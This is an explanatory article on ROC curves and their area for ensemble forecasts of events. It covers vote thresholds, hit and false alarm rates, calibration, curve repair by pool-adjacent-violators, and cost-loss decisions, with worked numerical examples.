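# ROC Curves and the Area Under Them for Ensemble Forecasts of Events

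## What is an ensemble forecast of an event, and how is a warning scored?

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve is a graph for judging forecasts of events that either happen or do not, such as a flood or a solar flare. Meteorologists tend to call it the relative operating characteristic. The curve plots the fraction of events that were warned of against the fraction of non-events that also drew a warning, as the forecaster becomes more willing to warn. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes it in one number. Weather and climate centres use both mainly for ensemble forecasts, which are sets of separate predictions for the same occasion. Most of the published experience therefore comes from meteorology, but the arithmetic works for any group of forecasters, human or machine, whose members can each answer yes or no.

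### Members and votes

A weather forecast begins with an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere, from which a computer model calculates later states. Observations never capture the starting state in full, and the atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny initial error can become large within days. Forecasters therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions, all consistent with the uncertainty in the observations. The Met Office's *What is an ensemble forecast?* calls the complete set of runs the ensemble and each run a member. If the members still agree several days ahead, the forecaster can be fairly confident. If they differ widely, the outcome is uncertain, and their spread gives some idea of the amount of uncertainty.

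The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts in 1979 without any estimate of their uncertainty, and produced its first ensemble forecasts in 1992. Its ensemble has 51 members, according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on ensemble forecasting. One of them, the control, uses the best available data and an unaltered model; the other 50 start from slightly altered conditions and run on slightly altered models. On its *Medium Range Ensemble* page, ECMWF cautions users against treating the control as the real forecast, because it is one member among the others. The centre also runs a 50-member ensemble with a machine-learning model, AIFS ENS. Those runs take so little time and computing power that ECMWF, in *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, mentions the potential for much larger ensembles.

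What a member predicts is usually a quantity, say 63 mm of rain. To turn it into a yes or a no, someone has to fix an event threshold, the value that defines the event. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, write the step out. Let an ensemble have *n* members, and let $I_i$ be 1 if member *i* forecasts the event and 0 if it does not. The vote count is then

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i$$

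and the vote share is $v/n$. The observation goes through the same threshold and also becomes a 1 or a 0. A good deal of detail disappears here. With the threshold at 50 mm, members predicting 51 mm and 120 mm cast the same vote, while a member predicting 49 mm votes no. If every member is equally likely to be right, the vote share can serve as a forecast probability of the event.

To turn a vote share into a warning, the forecaster needs a vote threshold, the smallest number of votes at which a warning goes out. Suppose the event is 50 mm of rain in 24 hours and 18 of 51 members predict it, a vote share of 35%. A dam operator whose threshold is 10 votes receives a warning, but a builder whose threshold is a majority, 26 votes, does not. Both use the same definition of heavy rain, but the builder needs more evidence before acting.

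Raising the event threshold to 80 mm would redefine the event, so every member and observation would have to be classified again, and the event would become rarer. Varying the vote threshold traces the ROC curve for a single event threshold, so changing the event threshold produces a new curve.

### Scoring the warnings

Once the outcome is known, each occasion falls into one of four groups. A warning followed by the event is a hit, and a warning without the event is a false alarm. An event without a warning is a miss, and an occasion with neither is a correct rejection. Depending on the study, an occasion may be a day at one weather station or one point on a model's grid on one date. *Ensemble Verification I*, a set of ECMWF training slides (Leutbecher, 2024), uses a hypothetical sample of 30 start dates and 2,200 grid points, which makes 66,000 occasions on which to check whether the temperature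 passed 25 °C.

A smaller case is easier to follow. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, the online guide of an international working group on how to check forecasts against outcomes, has an invented year of daily rain forecasts:

| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 82 hits (*a*) | 38 false alarms (*b*) | 120 |
| No warning | 23 misses (*c*) | 222 correct rejections (*d*) | 245 |
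| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

Five fractions from this table matter for what follows. Several have more than one name in the literature.

| Measure | Calculation | Rain example | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, *H* | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | 82/105 = 0.78 | probability of detection |
| False alarm rate, *F* | *b* / (*b* + *d*) | 38/260 = 0.15 | probability of false detection |
| False alarm ratio | *b* / (*a* + *b*) | 38/120 = 0.32 | probability of false alarm |
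| Precision | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 82/120 = 0.68 | success ratio, post agreement |
| Base rate | (*a* + *c*) / all occasions | 105/365 = 0.29 | event frequency |

The ROC curve uses only the hit rate and the false alarm rate. It needs both, because anyone can reach a hit rate of 1 by warning every day. *Common Verification Methods*, a chapter of a 1989 survey for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), has a less extreme example from 701 temperature forecasts at 11 stations in Atlantic Canada. The forecasts had missed several spells of extreme cold, below −20 °C. Forecasting 10 degrees colder throughout would have caught all but one of them, but false alarms would have risen dramatically. A table of only hits and misses would have made the colder forecasts look better.

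The Met Office's *Relative operating characteristic (ROC)* page gives an example from seasonal forecasting that uses both thresholds. The event is a season in the warmest fifth of the record somewhere in North America, and a user acts whenever the forecast probability exceeds 40%, a level the Met Office calls the trigger. Over 16 years of forecasts, this rule gives a hit rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 15%. A more cautious user could choose a lower trigger without changing the definition of a warm season.

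The false alarm rate and the false alarm ratio share a numerator and very nearly a name, and people mix them up constantly. The false alarm rate answers a question about quiet days: on how many of them did a warning go out anyway? The false alarm ratio concerns the warnings, and how many of those came to nothing. In the rain example the two differ by a factor of two, which is mild. For rare events they can lie at opposite ends of the scale. Finley's tornado forecasts, published in 1884 and a standard test case ever since, comprise 2,803 yes-or-no forecasts. As tabulated in CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, they include 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct rejections. The false alarm ratio is 72%. The false alarm rate is 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%. (The same table shows why nobody should score such forecasts by the percentage correct. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic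 pointed out that saying "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.)

Specialists, too, sometimes confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. *False alarms and close calls*, an article on US tornado warnings, gave the national "false alarm rate" for 2003 as 0.76 and explained that only one warning in four had proved right. That figure is the false alarm ratio; a false alarm rate of 0.76 would mean tornado warnings on about three quarters of all the occasions without a tornado. The 2009 corrigendum, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?*, corrected the term and reported that, of 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007 that used the terms, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. It recommended that authors spell out their calculations.

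In its *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics*, the US National Weather Service warns readers not to confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. But the same entry describes the rate as false alarms divided by "the total number of events observed", while the formula beside it correctly divides by the non-events. It is therefore safer to check the denominator of any published figure.

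### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination and calibration are two largely separate qualities of a good forecast. Discrimination is the forecast's ability to differ between occasions with and without the event. For example, an ensemble discriminates if more of its members predict rain before wet days than before dry ones. Calibration, which meteorologists usually call reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated system gives a 70% chance that the temperature will pass some threshold, the temperature passes it on 70% of those occasions.

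The difference has a compact mathematical form, which Mason (1999), in *Integrated verification procedures for forecasts and warnings*, takes from earlier work by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler. Write *f* for the forecast and *x* for the outcome. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

$$p(f,x) = p(f)\,p(x \mid f) = p(x)\,p(f \mid x)$$

The term $p(x \mid f)$ gives the frequency of the event after each kind of forecast, which is needed to check calibration. The term $p(f \mid x)$ gives the spread of forecasts before events and, separately, before non-events. It describes discrimination and determines the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F*. The base rate is in a separate term, $p(x)$, so it does not appear in the formula for *H* or *F*, while precision depends on it heavily.

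A forecast can be well calibrated without distinguishing events from non-events, and vice versa. A forecaster who states the long-run frequency of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated in a stable climate but does not distinguish wet days from dry ones. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated ensemble ruins its calibration but keeps the occasions in the same order, from least to most likely. A user who also halves the probability that triggers a warning gets exactly the same warnings as before, so the ROC curve does not change. For this reason, JWGFVR describes the curve as a measure of potential usefulness and pairs it with the reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against forecast probability.

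Glahn (2004), in *Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification*, calls the neglect of calibration a major deficiency. Glahn disputes the usual defence, that users can learn a system's bias and adjust for it, because the provider may notice the same bias and remove it, which would turn the user's adjustment into an error. This objection seems right for anyone who has to act on the probabilities as issued, but it matters less to a developer who can recalibrate before release.

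### From radar to weather forecasting

The method comes from signal detection theory, the study of decisions made on noisy evidence. The psychologist John Swets borrowed the idea from Second World War radar experts and adapted it to human judgement, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets* profile. A radar operator sees blips that may be aircraft or noise and must decide how strong a blip has to be before raising the alarm. The operator's caution is separate from the equipment's ability to distinguish aircraft from noise.

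A single accuracy score mixes how well someone can tell two cases apart with how readily they say yes. The article on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) illustrates this with two people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. One has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.16; the other has 0.98 and 0.50. With equal numbers of old and new faces, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. If the strength of memory follows two normal distributions of equal spread, one for old faces and one for new, both people separate the two equally well, and the second scores lower because they say yes much more readily. In an ensemble forecast, the vote threshold sets how readily a warning is given.

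Ian Mason brought the approach into meteorology in papers published in 1980 and 1982, building on a 1973 article by Swets. Scores for yes-or-no forecasts had changed little until then. Mason objected that they depend on the climate of the sample and on the forecaster's decision threshold, and so can mislead about skill, an objection restated in the 1999 report. His proposal gained acceptance slowly. The survey of verification methods by Stanski and colleagues (WMO, 1989) opened its chapter on new ideas with signal detection theory. Harvey and colleagues thoroughly reviewed the underlying concepts in 1992, and Hamill and Juras cite a WMO document from the same year for the curve's place in the organisation's verification standard. In 2004 Glahn ranked the approach's arrival as possibly the second most important event in the meteorological literature on verification, and credited it with making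 "hit rate", "false alarm rate" and "base rate" common terms there.

Forecast centres now use the ROC curve routinely. The Met Office prepares regional ROC curves and maps of the area under the curve for its seasonal temperature and rainfall forecasts, and refers readers to the international verification system for long-range forecasts. The Japan Meteorological Agency defines its hit rate and false alarm rate specifically to plot the curve (JMA, 2023). ECMWF's public chart catalogue lists *Relative Operating Characteristics (ROC)* as a product for sub-seasonal forecasts, which look some weeks ahead. Its user guide, in the chapter *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, refers users to current ROC diagrams from day 5 onwards, which covers much of the medium range, and advises them to check these together with reliability diagrams before trusting a forecast signal.

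The same steps work for any forecast that gives a probability, even if it doesn't come from an ensemble. The Space Weather Prediction Center of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes ROC curves for its solar flare forecasts from 1996 to the present. It gives the number of flares with each plot because a curve based on only a few events is an unreliable measure of skill.

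## How do member votes trace the curve?

One vote threshold gives one table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, and therefore one hit rate and one false alarm rate. To get a ROC curve, the forecaster fills in the table again at every possible vote threshold, using the same forecasts and the same outcomes each time. For an ensemble of *M* members the steps are:

1. Choose the event threshold and turn every member's forecast, and every observation, into a yes or a no.
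2. Count the yes votes on each occasion.
3. Fix a vote threshold *k* and treat every occasion with at least *k* votes as a warning.
4. Fill in the table and compute the false alarm rate *F* and the hit rate *H*.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every *k* from *M* down to 1.
6. Plot the pairs with *F* on the horizontal axis and *H* on the vertical, add the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), and join neighbouring points with straight lines.

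The curve's two corners come from rules that ignore the forecast. Setting *k* = 0 means always warning, which catches every event but also turns every non-event into a false alarm, so both rates are 1. Never warning gives (0, 0). Ben Bouallègue and Richardson (2021), in *On the ROC area of ensemble forecasts for rare events*, count *M* + 1 thresholds, from 0 to *M* votes. Some thresholds may give the same point, as 4 and 5 do if no occasion has exactly four votes. Changing the event threshold means going back to step 1, so Ben Bouallègue and Richardson draw separate curves for 1, 20 and 50 mm of rain a day, all from the same 50-member ECMWF ensemble.

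Many descriptions use probabilities where these steps use votes. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2025) built 50-member ensembles by running AI weather models from slightly altered starting conditions. They divided the vote count by 51 to get a probability, then raised a probability threshold from 0 to 1. Dividing by 51 instead of 50 doesn't move any point on the curve, because the occasions stay in the same order. It does keep the probability just under 1 even when the vote is unanimous, so a threshold of 1 produces no warnings and automatically gives the corner (0, 0). The size of the threshold steps matters more, because software that tries only 0.1, 0.2 and so on uses 10 of the 50 vote thresholds and skips the lowest four.

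Hamill and Juras get the same curve without counting votes, by sorting the members of each forecast from lowest to highest and treating each rank as a single forecast. Suppose five members predict 12, 31, 48, 55 and 80 mm, and the event is more than 50 mm. Two members vote yes, so the second-highest member is above 50 mm and the third-highest is not. The second-highest member is above 50 mm only when at least two members vote yes, and always when they do, so a forecaster who follows it warns on the same days as one who requires at least two votes. For the corners of the curve, Hamill and Juras add two fictitious members, in effect one that never predicts the event and one that always does.

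### A worked example

Take an ensemble of 5 members and a record of 100 days, with the event on 20 of them. The days divide by vote count as follows:

| Votes | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event days | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Non-event days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 50 | 80 |

At a threshold of 3, the warning days are those with 3, 4 or 5 votes. They include 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 of the event days and 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 of the others. The hit rate is therefore 15/20 = 0.75 and the false alarm rate 7/80 = 0.0875. The same sums for the other thresholds fill the table:

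| Vote threshold *k* | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | *F* | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 79 | 0.0125 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 11 | 9 | 3 | 77 | 0.0375 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 7 | 73 | 0.0875 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 | 15 | 65 | 0.1875 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 19 | 1 | 30 | 50 | 0.375 | 0.95 |
| 0 (always warn) | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

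A forecaster who warns only when all five members predict an event gives one false alarm but misses 14 of the 20 events. Lowering the threshold to four votes catches five more events and adds two false alarms, and lowering it to three catches another four events and adds four false alarms. After that, false alarms rise much faster than events caught. A threshold of two votes catches three more events but adds eight false alarms, and a threshold of one catches one more event but adds 15. No member predicted the last event, so the only way to be sure of catching it is to warn every day, which adds 50 false alarms. The best threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

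On the graph, the points climb steeply near the left edge and then flatten out. Lowering the threshold only adds warnings, so neither rate can fall. The Met Office describes the curve of a skilful system as bowing towards the top left corner, while forecasts no better than guessing lie along the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. All five points here are well above the diagonal.

Unlike the table, an unlabelled curve doesn't show that the point (0.0875, 0.75) comes from a threshold of three votes, or that events happened on 20 of the 100 days. Given the threshold labels and the totals of 20 days with events and 80 without, a reader could rebuild the whole table. For example, 0.75 × 20 gives the 15 hits and 0.0875 × 80 gives the 7 false alarms. In *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves*, Gneiting and Vogel (2021) prove more generally that, for any numerical score, the curve,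 the base rate and the frequency of each score together determine the full joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes.

### The slope of each segment

When the threshold drops from four votes to three, the new warnings fall on exactly the days with three votes. The hit rate rises by the share of event days that had three votes, 4/20 = 0.20, and the false alarm rate rises by the share of non-event days that had three votes, 4/80 = 0.05. The slope of the segment is 0.20/0.05 = 4. For any vote count *v*, writing $H_v$ and $F_v$ for the rates at threshold *v*,

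$$\frac{H_v - H_{v+1}}{F_v - F_{v+1}} = \frac{P(v \text{ votes} \mid \text{event})}{P(v \text{ votes} \mid \text{no event})}$$

The right-hand side is the likelihood ratio of that vote count. It measures how much more common the count is before events than before non-events, and so how strongly the count should shift anyone's opinion about whether an event will occur.

| Votes | Share of event days | Share of non-event days | Likelihood ratio (slope) | Event frequency |
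|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.0125 | 24 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 10 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 3/11 = 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.27 | 1/16 = 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.08 | 1/51 = 0.02 |

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the forecast doesn't change the chance of the event. Two votes out of five are mild evidence for the event here, although most members voted no. A single vote is evidence against it. In this record the event followed on only one such day in 16, well below the base rate of 20%, so one member in five predicting a flood did not mean a 20% chance of one.

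The last two columns are linked through odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If $p_v$ is the event frequency after *v* votes and $\pi$ is the base rate, then

$$\frac{p_v}{1-p_v} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The base rate of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Three votes multiply those odds by 4, which makes them even, and the event happened on four of the eight days with three votes. Because the base-rate odds $\pi/(1-\pi)$ are the same for every vote count, a steeper slope always means a higher event frequency.

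The slope compares shares of two groups of different sizes, so it generally differs from the ratio of extra hits to extra false alarms. Between thresholds 4 and 3 the slope is 4, yet the forecaster gains four hits and four false alarms. Because there are 80 non-event days and 20 event days, four days change the false alarm rate a quarter as much as they change the hit rate. With 2,000 non-event days instead of 80, a slope of 4 would mean 25 extra false alarms for each extra hit.

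The event frequencies also differ from the vote shares. The event occurred 86% of the time when all five members voted for it, 50% of the time when three did and 27% of the time when two did. This ensemble overestimates the chance of the event at every vote count except zero. The ROC curve does not measure calibration, so these differences do not affect it.

### Why straight lines can join the points

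Points on the segment between the two-vote and three-vote thresholds represent a random choice between those thresholds. Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin each morning, requiring three votes after heads and two after tails. Days with three or more votes always get a warning, and days with exactly two votes get a warning half the time. On average, this yields 16.5 hits and 11 false alarms, so *H* is 0.825 and *F* is 0.1375, midway between the segment's endpoints. A weighted coin would reach any other point on the segment.

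Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, set out the general case. If the forecaster applies threshold *j* to a random proportion α of occasions and threshold *k* to the rest, the expected rates are

$$F = \alpha F_j + (1-\alpha)F_k, \qquad H = \alpha H_j + (1-\alpha)H_k$$

The result is a straight line because the denominators stay fixed at 20 event days and 80 non-event days, whatever the threshold. The denominator of precision is the number of warnings, which changes with the threshold. In the example, precision is 6/7 = 0.86 at a threshold of 5 and 19/49 = 0.39 at a threshold of 1. Choosing between these thresholds by coin toss gives on average 12.5 hits among 28 warnings, a precision of 0.45, which is below the 0.62 midway between the two precisions. This is why Pic and colleagues reject drawing straight lines between many of the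 points on a graph of precision against hit rate.

The straight lines between points on the curve represent performance that a forecaster could obtain only by guessing among occasions with the same forecast score. Few forecasters would decide a flood warning at random, so the argument for the lines matters mainly for comparisons. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, an earlier version of their article, point out that straight lines allow a fair comparison between scores with only a few levels and continuous scores.

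The segment from (0.375, 0.95) to (1, 1) covers more than half the width of the graph and comes entirely from the 51 days with no votes. Someone who warned on a random half of those days would have an even chance of catching the one remaining event and would raise about 25 false alarms. When events are rare and the ensemble is small, the observed points bunch in the lower left corner, and a segment like this can take up most of the graph.

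A program that sorts the days by forecast and plots them one at a time can draw the wrong curve, because the order of days with the same forecast is arbitrary. In the group of 51 days, if the single event day comes first, the line rises at once to *H* = 1 and then runs level to the corner. If it comes last, the line stays at 0.95 until the end. The algorithm in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* avoids this by tallying all cases with the same forecast before it plots the next point. This matters for an ensemble of five because its 100 days share only six possible forecasts, so nearly all the days are tied.

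### Forecasts with only one point

A yes-or-no forecast has no threshold to vary, so it gives only one point. For the invented year of rain forecasts in the previous section, that point is (0.15, 0.78). Joining it to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) makes a curve of two straight pieces. A user can reach points on the lower piece by ignoring some of the warnings at random, and points on the upper piece by adding warnings on randomly chosen days when the forecast was dry.

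If the five-member ensemble had reported only its majority decision, it too would have had one point, (0.0875, 0.75). The other four points from the full vote all lie above the lines joining that point to the corners, so reporting the votes improves the curve even though no member has become more accurate. The same effect can contribute to an ensemble's advantage when a study compares it with a single run. Almeida and colleagues tested four ways of altering the starting conditions on the August 2022 floods in Pakistan and heatwave in China. All four produced ensembles that separated extreme days from other days better than the single forecast from the same model. Part of such a gain may come simply from having more thresholds to choose from, which benefits users but is different from better physics or training.

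A single run can trace a whole curve if it predicts an amount. Pic and colleagues keep the event fixed and vary the predicted value at which they issue a warning. If the event is 50 mm, a cautious user might act whenever the run predicts at least 35 mm, and a reluctant one only at 70 mm or more. Each choice gives a different table, and so another point on the curve. When a published comparison gives the single run only one point, the study may have discarded the predicted amounts.

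### Dents in the curve

In the worked example, the slopes fall from left to right (24, 10, 4, 1.5, 0.27 and 0.08), so the curve has the shape mathematicians call concave. Gneiting and Vogel note that machine-learning papers often call the same shape convex, and that medical and psychological papers call it proper.

The curve's shape matters because warning at three or more votes makes sense only if four votes are at least as strong a sign of the event as three. Gneiting and Vogel state that three conditions are equivalent: the curve is concave, the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises, and the probability of the event never falls as the score rises. For vote counts, this follows from the slopes of the segments, which are the likelihood ratios. The segments run from the highest vote count on the left to the lowest on the right, so the slopes never increase from left to right exactly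 when the likelihood ratios never decrease with more votes. The odds formula extends the equivalence to event frequencies.

A dent therefore means that the event was less frequent at a higher vote count. Moving three of the event days in the example from four votes to three produces one. The event then occurs on 2 of the 4 days with four votes and on 7 of the 11 days with three. The point for threshold 4 drops from (0.0375, 0.55) to (0.0375, 0.40), while the other points stay where they were. It now lies below the line between the points for thresholds 5 and 3, which has a hit rate of 0.45 at the same false alarm rate. A forecaster could reach that point on the line, and so catch more events than with threshold 4, by using threshold 3 on a random third of the days and threshold 5 on the rest.

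An earlier version of Gneiting and Vogel's paper cites medical researchers who call it irrational, and in medical decisions unethical, to apply thresholds directly to a score with a dented curve. This is hard to dispute when the dent is known to be real, but the dent in the example rests on only 15 days. One more event day with four votes would put the two frequencies at 3 in 5 and 7 in 11, or 0.60 against 0.64, which is weak evidence that the order is wrong. Gneiting and Vogel also note that curves from actual samples are typically not concave. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013), which deals with observers who rate cases on a scale, treats every dent as chance variation from too few cases in a category. Its argument is that observers do not perform worse than guessing, as a real dent would require them to do within the categories concerned.

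The usual repair is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which merges neighbouring vote counts whose event frequencies are in the wrong order. It works in four steps:

1. List the vote counts from lowest to highest with their event frequencies.
2. Find two neighbours where the higher count has the lower frequency.
3. Merge them into one group and compute the frequency from the combined days.
4. Check the new group against its neighbours, and continue until the frequencies never fall.

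In the dented example, the event frequencies for 0 to 5 votes are 0.02, 0.06, 0.27, 0.64, 0.50 and 0.86. The algorithm merges three and four votes into one group with 9 events in 15 days, a frequency of 0.60. This lies between 0.27 and 0.86, so the algorithm stops. The merge removes threshold 4 and replaces the dent with a straight line of slope 6.

Sometimes a merger affects more than one neighbour. Gneiting and Vogel's earlier version includes a toy data set of 12 cases with seven score levels. From the lowest score to the highest, the event frequencies are 0, 1, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. The second level has one case, an event, and the third has two cases, both non-events. Merging them gives a frequency of 1/3, the same as the fourth level, so all three levels share one value. The top two levels also share a value, so the seven levels become four: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

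Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull*, showed that this procedure is equivalent to pulling a string tight over the original points, so that it touches the outermost points and passes over the dents. The algorithm also replaces each score with an observed event frequency, which calibrates the forecast on the sample. The original example has no dents, so the algorithm would relabel five votes as 0.86, four as 0.71 and so on, and leave the curve unchanged.

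Merging the two vote counts is safer than reversing them when the dent rests on only a few days. Reversing them in the dented example would mean warning on days with five votes or three, but not four. In this sample that rule has a hit rate of 0.65 and a false alarm rate of 0.0625, while the repaired curve gives a hit rate of 0.60 at the same false alarm rate. But the rule depends on four days, so nobody should trust it. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) describes the requirement that probabilities never fall as a safeguard of this kind, since it prevents the fit from improving performance beyond the stretched line. If a dent persists over thousands of occasions, it might come from an error that many members share, and a developer would do better to examine those occasions than to merge the counts.

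Pic and colleagues recommend comparing forecasts by their repaired curves, because the repaired curve is the best a user can get from the forecast without additional information. In small samples, however, a forecast with many accidental dents gains more from the repair than one with few, because the repair can only raise a curve and uses the same outcomes the forecast is tested against. Where the original and repaired curves differ visibly, it is safer to choose the mergers on one set of occasions and draw the curve from another.

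## How many votes should trigger a warning?

The ROC curve of the five-member ensemble gives the hit rate and false alarm rate of seven rules, from never warning to always warning. Choosing among them requires two facts that are not on the graph: the base rate, π, which determines how many false alarms come with each hit, and how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, which differs from user to user.

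### Costs and losses

Meteorologists usually describe the harm with the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces back to the early twentieth century. On each occasion the user either acts or does nothing. Acting costs *C* whether or not the event occurs, and protects fully against it. Doing nothing is free unless the event occurs, in which case the user loses *L*. For a road authority, *C* might be the cost of gritting and *L* the cost of delays and accidents on icy roads. The decision depends on the ratio α = *C*/*L*, which lies between 0 and 1 because nobody should pay more for protection than the loss it prevents.

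Take a user with *C* = 1 and *L* = 5, so that α = 0.2, who acts on every warning from the five-member ensemble. Over the 100 days the expenses are:

| Vote threshold | Days of action | Missed events | Expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 5 | 7 | 14 | 77 |
| 4 | 14 | 9 | 59 |
| 3 | 22 | 5 | 47 |
| 2 | 33 | 2 | 43 |
| 1 | 49 | 1 | 54 |
| Always act | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Perfect foresight | 20 | 0 | 20 |

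Lowering the threshold from three votes to two adds 11 days of action, at a cost of 11, and prevents three losses totaling 15. Lowering it again, to one vote, costs another 16 and prevents only one loss of 5, so the user should keep the threshold at two.

### The slope at the best point

The same reasoning works for any curve. The user acts on a fraction π*H* + (1 − π)*F* of all occasions and suffers an unprotected event on a fraction π(1 − *H*), so the average expense per occasion is

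$$E = C\,[\pi H + (1-\pi)F] + L\,\pi(1-H)$$

Dividing by *L* and collecting terms gives

$$\frac{E}{L} = \pi - \pi(1-\alpha)H + \alpha(1-\pi)F$$

Lowering the vote threshold by one raises the hit rate by Δ*H* and the false alarm rate by Δ*F*. The expense falls if the gain from the extra hits outweighs the cost of the extra false alarms, that is, if

$$\frac{\Delta H}{\Delta F} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

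The left side is the slope of the next segment, which equals the likelihood ratio of the vote count it adds. On a concave curve, the user can start from "never warn" and keep lowering the threshold as long as the slope of the next segment is greater than the right side. On a smooth curve, the best point is where the two sides are equal.

In the second factor, α/(1 − α) equals *C*/(*L* − *C*). A false alarm wastes *C*, and a miss costs *L* − *C* more than a hit would have. A user who can't put a price on either can still say how many false alarms would be worth accepting to turn one miss into a hit. If the answer is nine, α is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Richardson (2014) points out that users without explicit costs know how the two errors compare.

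When π = 0.2, the first factor is 4. The slopes of the example curve, from five votes down to none, are 24, 10, 4, 1.5, 0.27 and 0.08.

- For α = 0.2 the required slope is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The two-vote segment is steeper than that and the one-vote segment is not, so the user acts at two votes.
- For α = 0.6 it is 4 × 1.5 = 6, and the user waits for four votes.
- For α = 0.05 it is about 0.21, and one vote is enough.

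The base rate can move the best point as far as the harm from each error does. The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* works through a medical case in which a missed disease shortens life by half a year and a false positive carries a risk equivalent to losing 0.05 years. Where 10% of the people screened have the disease, the required slope is 0.90, and the best cutoff on the test catches 80% of cases with a false alarm rate of 17%. If prevalence is 1% instead, with the same test and the same harm from each error, the required slope is 9.9, and the best cutoff catches only 42% of cases with a false alarm rate of 1%.

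### Acting on a probability

A user who knows how often the event follows each vote count can skip the slopes. The previous section showed that the odds of the event after *v* votes are the base-rate odds times the likelihood ratio. Substituting that into the rule above cancels the base rate and leaves

$$\frac{p_v}{1-p_v} > \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \text{or simply} \qquad p_v > \alpha$$

On days when the event has probability *p*, acting costs *C* and not acting costs *pL* on average, so acting is cheaper on average when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*. The base rate still matters, but *p* already accounts for it.

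In *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2018) state the general rule that the user acts when the probability of the event given the forecast exceeds α. If the vote shares are calibrated, that probability is the vote share. If they are not, the user has to correct them first. In the example, the event followed only 6% of one-vote days, although one vote is a share of 0.2. A user with α = 0.1, *C* = 1 and *L* = 10 would therefore spend less by waiting for two votes (53) than by acting at one (59).

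The few published estimates of α are low. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. If the share of votes in a 51-member ensemble is a calibrated probability, a road authority with an α of 0.125 should send out the gritters at 7 votes, whereas a majority rule would require 26.

### Potential economic value

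An expense of 43 means little until it has something to stand beside. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, use two benchmarks. The upper one is a hypothetical oracle that is never wrong, so that the user acts only before events. The lower one is a user who knows the base rate and nothing else, and therefore either always acts or never acts, whichever is cheaper. The relative value of a forecast is the share of the gap between them that it closes:

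$$V = \frac{E_{\text{base rate}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{base rate}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

At two votes, the user with α = 0.2 gets (100 − 43)/(100 − 20) = 0.7125. The hit rate minus the false alarm rate at that threshold is 0.90 − 0.1875, which is also 0.7125. The match comes from α being equal to the base rate. If *s* stands for the required slope, the formula for *V* simplifies to

$$V = H - sF \quad (\alpha \ge \pi), \qquad V = (1-F) - \frac{1-H}{s} \quad (\alpha \le \pi)$$

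When α = π, *s* is 1 and both expressions become *H* − *F*. As α moves away from π in either direction, the term after the minus sign grows and the value falls. A given threshold therefore has the most value for the user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. The base rate doesn't help that user decide, because always acting and never acting cost the same.

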